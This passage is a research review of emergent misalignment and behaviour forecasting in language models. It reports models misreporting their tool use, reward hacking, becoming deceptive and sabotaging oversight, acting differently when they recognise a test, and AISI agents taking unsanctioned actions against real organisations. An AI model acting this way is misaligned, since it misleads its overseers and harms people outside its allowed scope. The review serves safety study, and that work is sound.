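*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the teaching dataset contained the same flawed code, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and others suggested that the effect depended on whether the answers implied a malicious assistant.

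Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained a secure-code and an insecure-code version of each, had both complete 240 unfinished sentences, and scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. This table gives the gap between the two versions in two training runs:

| Model | Parameters | Gap, run 1 | Gap, run 2 |
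|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven open models did not show the effect. GPT-4o did, with a gap of 2.38.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67. But that correlation comes mainly from the models above 200 billion parameters, and the two DeepSeek models, which are the same size, behaved differently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 datasets.

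The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much. All 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became significantly misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. This kind of spread is less surprising, because many of the test sentences concern safety and harm.

The amount of training also matters. In the runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had acquired an average of 93% of the coding skill by the last checkpoint before the gap in misalignment became significant. Stopping there would have avoided most of the harm. When models were trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared after 39% of the learning, and stopping early could not separate the misalignment from the learning.

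### A persona in the activations

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. They generated bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the advice for each subject. Every version became broadly misaligned. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

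To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared each feature's average activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction v:

new activation = old activation + αv

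A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The researchers kept α small enough that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent.

Strengthening any one of ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activity distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

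Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, because strengthening that character makes the training examples more probable. The model then picks up the character's other habits too. Similarly, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

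The toxic persona explains only part of the misbehaviour, however. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the pattern produced by a single feature. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found features that had become less active after fine-tuning. Restoring some of these also realigned the models, although many of the most effective ones did little to misalign the original model when weakened.

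Persona vectors reach a similar result without an autoencoder. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers start from a written description of a trait and automatically collect activations from a model that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

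Developers can track how strongly a model's activations point along a trait's vector, v, or subtract v to suppress the trait. Chen and others (2025) introduced this method and used it to show that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's persona broadly. Later researchers made two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions used in psychology and found that they could combine traits by adding their vectors.

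Nadaf's study of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives the strongest causal evidence that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped by 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected for random directions. But directions for writing style overlapped even more, by 0.80, so overlap alone isn't very informative.

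The interventions are more persuasive. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, 0.0% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked learning from the bad examples altogether. The study also covers only one model and has not been independently repeated.

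### Whether different fine-tunes share a direction

Soligo and others reported in 2025 that a direction found in one misaligned model also worked in others, as would be expected if fine-tuning always strengthened the same persona. According to Li and colleagues, the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. Removing a direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in another.

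The datasets in that study all took the form of someone asking for advice. Li and colleagues added datasets in other formats and got very different results:

| Base model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
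| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Format therefore changed the direction even when the content stayed the same. Switching datasets between the advice and code formats also reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

Li and colleagues then removed misalignment directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model increased them to 15.3%. This is one test on one model, but a developer who treated the insecure-code direction as universal would have made this model worse.

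Models could also share a direction without sharing a circuit. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not established whether the same components contribute in each model.

Li and colleagues also question whether "persona" is the right word. Across four models trained on insecure code, misaligned answers were more common on prompts that the base model represented as similar to the training data. The correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and misalignment averaged −0.75. When the researchers instead told the base models to act evil, the average was −0.08, which suggests a more uniform change across prompts. But the models varied widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the two methods barely differed on this measure.

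### Reward hacking and reworded training prompts

Supervised examples contain a lot of information about the character who might have written them, while a reward contains much less. Wang and colleagues nevertheless produced misalignment by reinforcement learning in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. They take this as a hint that the training drew on something the model already represented. Some of the trained models referred to characters such as a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. The misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had no safety training, a difference the researchers did not see with supervised fine-tuning.

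Models can also find ways to get a high reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Anthropic researchers (MacDiarmid and others, 2025) reported broader misalignment from reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products.

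They also greatly reduced the spread by adding a sentence to the training prompts saying that the behaviour was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Like the teaching dataset, the added sentence is meant to give the bad behaviour an innocent explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which inoculation prompting cut misalignment from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave the trait in place but tie it to a context. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt telling it to do so. When they repeated the prompt at test time, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had generated the training answers itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the figure was 11.6%. The teaching dataset had a similar problem. GPT-4.1 models trained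 on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

Diluting the bad data had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the researchers asked it to fill in its answers as a Python string.

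The effect can occur without any change to the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of risky financial advice into the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 32.4% of the time when the examples were presented as the assistant's earlier answers, and 0.7% of the time when the same text was presented as documents. This fits the idea that the model draws on evidence about which character it is playing, since only the first presentation attributes the advice to the assistant.

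Misalignment can also be easy to reverse, or at least appear so. Wang and colleagues realigned a model trained on insecure code in 35 steps, using four examples of secure code per step. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported nearly instant realignment at first, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. With lengths equalised, models could be pushed back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. The paper found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

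### A workspace of words the model could say

Some whole-model structure is unrelated to personality. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked in these models for a counterpart to the global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. On that theory, many specialised processes run separately in the brain, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can use. The researchers tested for the functions of such a workspace and took no position on whether models have experiences.

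Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Let h be the residual stream at some layer. The researchers measure how a small change in h changes the final layer's output at the same and later positions, and average over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The scores for each word are then

word scores = U · norm(J h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and U is the matrix that the model uses to convert its final vector into word scores. Averaging over prompts is important, because it picks out concepts that the model could talk about in many contexts, including ones it is not about to mention.

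Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at a time. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of states that a few of these directions can combine to form. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and made simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The active words were mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, they often named intermediate ideas that the model did not state, and in the last few layers they gave the next word of the output. In a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, for example, the middle-layer words included "reward" and "bias".

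The account also led to a new prediction that if a model reasons using representations of what it might say, training it to say something when interrupted should affect its behaviour even when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original situations without the interruption, and removing the new concepts from the J-space undid most of the improvement. A prediction like this is better evidence than a striking example because it could easily have been wrong.

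There are good reasons for caution, including several the researchers give. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, the limit on how many words can be active at once is somewhat arbitrary, and a transformer has no recurrent loops like those in the brain. The method also selects representations by their effect on words, so it is unsurprising that the model can report them. The claim that they also matter for reasoning is more interesting.

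Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, and these appear in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The two exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to their input. That probably improved the paper, but it is no substitute for independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the results don't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

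### Whether a persona direction is an effective theory

A direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is a list of 5,120 numbers, and the model has nearly three million times as many weights. The direction represents only one trait but affects answers on many subjects. This looks like the kind of coarse-graining the top-down view requires.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* suggests three tests for any supposedly emergent ability: whether a simple internal mechanism tracks it, whether intervening on that mechanism changes it, and whether the weights add nothing to a forecast of it once the mechanism is known. Persona directions do well on the first two tests.

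A single direction does not capture everything needed to predict a model's behaviour. The toxic persona doesn't account for factual errors, so predicting both illegal advice and false answers requires at least one more variable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in markedly different ways, and that a low rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours. A handful of features might predict behaviour better than one. Wang and colleagues found that the balance between their ten features partly predicted how a model would misbehave, but they say their understanding of the relationship is limited.

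### Forecasts made before the behaviour appeared

The persona account came after Betley and others found the behaviour, but it has since had some success in forecasting misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, although their tests showed no misalignment at that point. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in the model trained to cheat on coding problems, which had passed the main test but was more deceptive on others. The feature is a useful warning sign, though the researchers chose it by studying models they already knew were misaligned.

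Li and colleagues used only the base model's activations to predict which prompts would draw misaligned answers after fine-tuning. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average of the training data in those activations, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. Prompts closer to the training average tended to draw more misaligned answers, with a correlation between distance and misalignment that averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that activations from before fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards.

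The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well the method could forecast a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. For the three advice datasets, the nearest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which may make bad answers easier to give. The method predicts which prompts will be affected most, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all.

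Nadaf tried to use the first step of fine-tuning to forecast later changes in the model's preference for misaligned answers. The step's effect on each group of prompts correlated with those changes at 0.77 to 0.80, mostly because some prompts were easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. A first step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the teaching versions, intended as the safe control, did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

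Forecasts also become less reliable when the wording changes. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of questions, which barely altered their meaning but could greatly change the answers. With the tokens added, distance from the training data no longer predicted misalignment. The ordinary misalignment direction correlated with misalignment scores at 0.34, −0.06 and 0.69 in three models. A direction fitted to predict each model's scores did better, at 0.53 to 0.75. Fitting it required hundreds of scored answers from the fine-tuned model, so a developer could use it to monitor a model they had already tested, but not to decide whether to train one.

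## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in other settings

Before each release, developers can observe a model only in the settings they test, but they want to know what it will do with other prompts and tools, and in much longer runs. Even a small change to a prompt can make such predictions unreliable. One forecast of which prompts would draw misaligned answers failed when a few random tokens were added to the end of a question.

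A model's conditional response is the probability that it takes each action in a given situation. Testers can measure this response in some situations, but whether the results extend to others depends on how the model's behaviour varies with the setting.

### Splitting behaviour between model and setting

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) borrows a formula from personality research, in which behaviour is a stable level plus a response to the situation plus noise. Comparing several models requires one more term:

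behaviour = overall average + model effect + setting effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is how far one model's average lies from the overall average, and the setting effect is how far one setting's average lies from it. The interaction is whatever is specific to one combination of model and setting. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same model in the same setting.

Suppose that testers measure how often two models break a rule, in short chats and in long tasks with tools. Here are two invented sets of results, averaged over enough runs to make noise negligible:

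| | Chat | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, model A | 10% | 30% |
| Case 1, model B | 20% | 40% |
| Case 2, model A | 10% | 40% |
| Case 2, model B | 30% | 20% |

Both cases contain the same four numbers, with an average of 25% and a variance of 125. In case 1, the models average 20% and 30%, each 5 points from the overall average, so the model contributes 5² = 25 to the variance. The settings average 15% and 35%, so the setting contributes 10² = 100. The setting accounts for 80% of the variance, the model for 20% and the interaction for none. In case 2, both models average 25%, so the model contributes nothing. The setting contributes 25 and the interaction contributes the remaining 100.

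Suppose the testers haven't yet tried model B on long tasks. In case 1, model A's rate rises by 20 points from chat to long tasks, and adding 20 points to model B's chat rate correctly predicts 40%. In case 2, the same method predicts 60%, but the true rate is 20%. Testers can therefore make good predictions despite a large setting effect if it is similar for every model, because they can measure it on one model and apply it to the others. If the interaction is large, they have to test every model in every setting, unless they can find out what the interaction depends on.

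People's behaviour also varies a great deal with the setting. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that stable differences between people account for only about 27% of the variation in the psychological traits expressed in Reddit posts. The psychologist William Fleeson responded to earlier findings of this kind by describing a personality as a characteristic distribution of behaviour, and testers could describe a model in the same way.

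### How much the prompt matters

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, split the variation in 12 models' answers by source. They asked each model for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten versions of the prompt 100 times. An automated system scored the ideas for originality, and the researchers also counted them.

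| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

The same prompts strongly affected one measure and barely affected the other, so no single figure describes how much a model's behaviour depends on the prompt. The prompt's share also depends on which prompts the researchers try. Five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona, and four made minor changes, such as adding spelling mistakes. If the researchers had tested only minor changes, the prompt's share for originality would probably have been smaller.

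A tester who runs each prompt once can't separate the prompt's effect from noise. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording changes accuracy, treats its own figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. Scoring adds more variation. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same items, and differences between the items accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores. More runs and more prompts reduce random error, but *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that they don't remove the effect of the scoring method. Testers have to vary the method to measure that effect.

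In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the goals in the system prompt significantly influenced how often GPT-5 behaved deceptively. Asking a model about itself isn't a reliable substitute for testing it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared models' answers to questionnaires about themselves with their behaviour on tasks. When the two took place in separate sessions, the link between them disappeared for sycophancy and weakened for honesty, but persisted on two other tasks.

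### Predicting success question by question

A model's average score on a benchmark does not show which questions it will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used 18 difficulty scales to try to predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly. The scales cover demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, and run from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rated 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on every scale.

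In the simplest version of the idea, a model has an ability level on each scale. If its levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale exceeds its level. For their forecasts, however, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor estimated the model's chance of success on a question from the question's 18 ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess.

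They scored the predictors by AUROC. This is the probability that a question the model got right receives a higher estimate than a question it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the model's average score for every question. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions provided a stronger comparison:

| Questions | Predictor using ratings | Fine-tuned language model |
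|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

This is good evidence for the top-down view. The predictor uses 19 numbers that people can understand, and as few as six give similar accuracy. None of them describes the model's internals, yet the predictor still works on tasks where nobody has measured the model, as an effective theory should.

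The method worked less well on the most capable models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, but developers most need forecasts for their newest and strongest models. The scales also measure only what a model can do, so they can't be used to predict whether a model that is able to deceive its users will do so. The researchers leave scales for such tendencies to future work.

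### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a failure that only one prompt in 100,000 brings out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability p that it produces the behaviour, even when p is tiny. They then extrapolate the highest probabilities, using the score

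score = −log(−log p)

The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest score rises by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. An invented example shows what this implies:

| Number of prompts | Highest probability among them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

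The number of zeros halves with each row. A tester with only the first two rows would have seen no failures, but could still forecast that a deployment with 100,000 prompts would include one that causes a failure a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of harmful instructions among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, but it may be enough for a developer who only needs to know whether a risk is negligible. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

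The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so it accounts for the difference in scale between testing and deployment but not for any difference in setting. Developers also need realistic examples of rare failures to study them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of generating such examples and found that no earlier training method beat fine-tuning the model on examples from repeated sampling.

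### Rerunning real conversations

One way to reduce the difference in setting is to test a new model on what users said to the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and had the new model write the next response. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results used to check them.

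For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On that content, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, but a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it did better on eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

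The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but there were 35.2. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rerun its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained even with the exact prompts, so the main cause was a mismatch between the test software and the real product, including its tools. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

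This is encouraging for prediction, because a developer can copy an environment much more easily than it can guess what users will say. Coding agents' environments are harder to copy, because their tools read and change files outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' replies. At first, another model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance level, when the imitator also had the original code, the earlier conversation and a record of past replies.

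Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use public conversations. Forecasts based on a public collection from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The public conversations were older and came from different users, which made the forecasts worse but not useless. Neither source would reliably reveal a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, and neither covers uses that first become possible with a new model.

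### Longer runs and inconsistent errors

The simulation regenerates one response at a time, while an agent may take hundreds of actions in a row. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how errors change as runs get longer. They separated errors that recur on every attempt from errors that vary between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

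Suppose two agents try to fix a program many times, and two automatic checks score each attempt. Agent A always passes the first check and always fails the second. Agent B passes each check half the time. Both agents fail half their checks, so both have an error of 0.5. Agent A's variance is zero, so its error-incoherence is zero. For agent B, bias² and variance are both 0.25, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.5. A forecaster who has watched both agents knows which check agent A will fail next time, but can give only a probability for each of agent B's checks.

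Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer runs tend to involve harder tasks, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

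Giving models a larger budget for reasoning slightly reduced the inconsistency, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause it. The result suggests that long reasoning is often a sign that a model is unsure. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy.

If this pattern holds for newer models, developers may be able to forecast how often long tasks will fail, but not what will go wrong in a given run. Combining several attempts reduces the inconsistency, but it can't undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

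Earlier turns in a conversation can also change behaviour systematically, as unrelated turns in chat format did in the experiments on misleading cues. Testers can measure this kind of shift and allow for it if they think to test longer conversations.

### When a model recognises the test

A test can fail to represent deployment simply because the model recognises it as a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, then

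measured rate = a × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − a) × rate when it doesn't

Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it recognises a test and breaks it 4% of the time otherwise. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, testers will measure 3%, which is close to the 4% they can expect in deployment. If it recognises 99%, they will measure 0.04%. They could correct for this by counting only the runs in which the model doesn't recognise the test, but they would need an average of 2,500 runs in total to see one violation.

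Models can recognise most tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious features like exam-style questions. It also classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for simulated deployments was similar.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can internally represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. Written reasoning may therefore miss some cases. The paper also reports that this representation doesn't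 reliably predict how much the model's output will change.

Training can make models more aware that they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI has also described models whose reasoning about graders became so elaborate by the end of capabilities-focused training that researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether the models thought they were in a test.

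A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always make the test misleading, though. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. If a strange request makes a model suspicious, the same request will probably do so in deployment, so the test is still representative. Suspicion caused by the environment is a problem because users won't reproduce that environment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why the Beam model mentioned tests more often when facing jailbreaks. The model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which may even help it resist.

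### Changing the representation of being tested

Researchers can try to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing a direction that distinguishes tests from deployment, much as they suppress persona directions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and others on a model trained to behave differently in tests. Steering made the model behave in tests more as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was being tested.

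In models without such training, the effects have been smaller. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's report that suppressing evaluation awareness in that model modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts. Other evaluations changed little. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness in two models didn't increase self-preservation in either. The researchers couldn't steer Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the highest rate of awareness in the sample (42.6%), so they couldn't tell whether its low rate of self-preservation (12.7%) reflected good behaviour or adaptation to the test. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8 again reported concerning hints of evaluation awareness with only modest effects on behaviour.

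These experiments can also mislead. The direction for "this is a test" may overlap with directions that control refusal, so steering could change the model's behaviour even if awareness played no part. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives a reason for this concern. In one open model, strengthening features for sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features for scheming did. Anthropic raised the related possibility that Opus 4.6 considers whether a request is a test as part of how it spots misuse, and that it would do the same in deployment.

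A useful control would apply the same steering to real conversations in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If misbehaviour rose just as much there, its rise in tests would probably not come from removing the model's awareness of being tested.

Prompts offer another way to intervene. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a specially trained model produced a marker when it took a prompt to be a test. Telling the model it was not being tested almost eliminated the marker and worked better than steering. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested.

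### Tests on the open internet

A test can also have real consequences. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the conditions differed from public use. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

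| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

These rates are a poor basis for forecasts. Most of the 19 actions that AISI counted came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That probably contributed to these actions, but other agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world, so it is unclear whether knowing they were being tested would have made them more or less careful.

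AISI had allowed internet access because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. In OpenAI's simulations, it was hard to predict a new model's behaviour more accurately than by assuming it would behave like the previous one. That assumption failed in AISI's case, where the agents had far more freedom.

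Results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a rate can depend on the test. In OpenAI's evaluation of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible, Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, compared with one of AISI's 35 runs. The two tests differed in their tasks and probably in what they counted, so we can't tell which condition caused the gap.

GPT-6 Astra, the next model, scored 0% on OpenAI's evaluation. This is a large improvement on the test, but it justifies a forecast for other settings only if the improvement carries over to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

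## From one agent to populations and teams

When agents work together, each agent's choices and messages enter the others' prompts. A developer can therefore test one agent thoroughly and still mispredict how a group will behave, if the group produces situations that the test left out.

Ashery and colleagues found a simple case of this in their naming game, in which groups of 24 and groups of 200 agents each settled on a single letter. When agents chose from a list of ten equally good letters, some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Agents running two of the four models already preferred some letters before they had played. Agents running the other two had no measurable preference, but groups of them still had favourites. The researchers call this a collective bias.

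The version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how such a bias begins. Agents running Llama 3.1 70B kept their letter after a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. These habits favoured neither letter, so agents still had no measurable preference in the second interaction. In the third, they chose M 56.3% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely histories. Most of the difference came from agents that had failed twice. Of these, agents that had played M and then Q chose M 84.8% of the time, while agents that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

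### A toy population

A small preference of this kind can lead a whole group to make the same choice. Suppose each agent remembers two choices, drawn at random from everyone's choices in the previous round. If the two match, it makes the same choice. If they differ, it chooses A 60% of the time. With an empty memory, it chooses A and B equally often.

Let x be the share of agents that chose A in the last round. A share x² of the agents then remember two As, and a share 2x(1 − x) have a split memory. The share choosing A in the next round is

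x² + 0.6 × 2x(1 − x) = x + 0.2x(1 − x)

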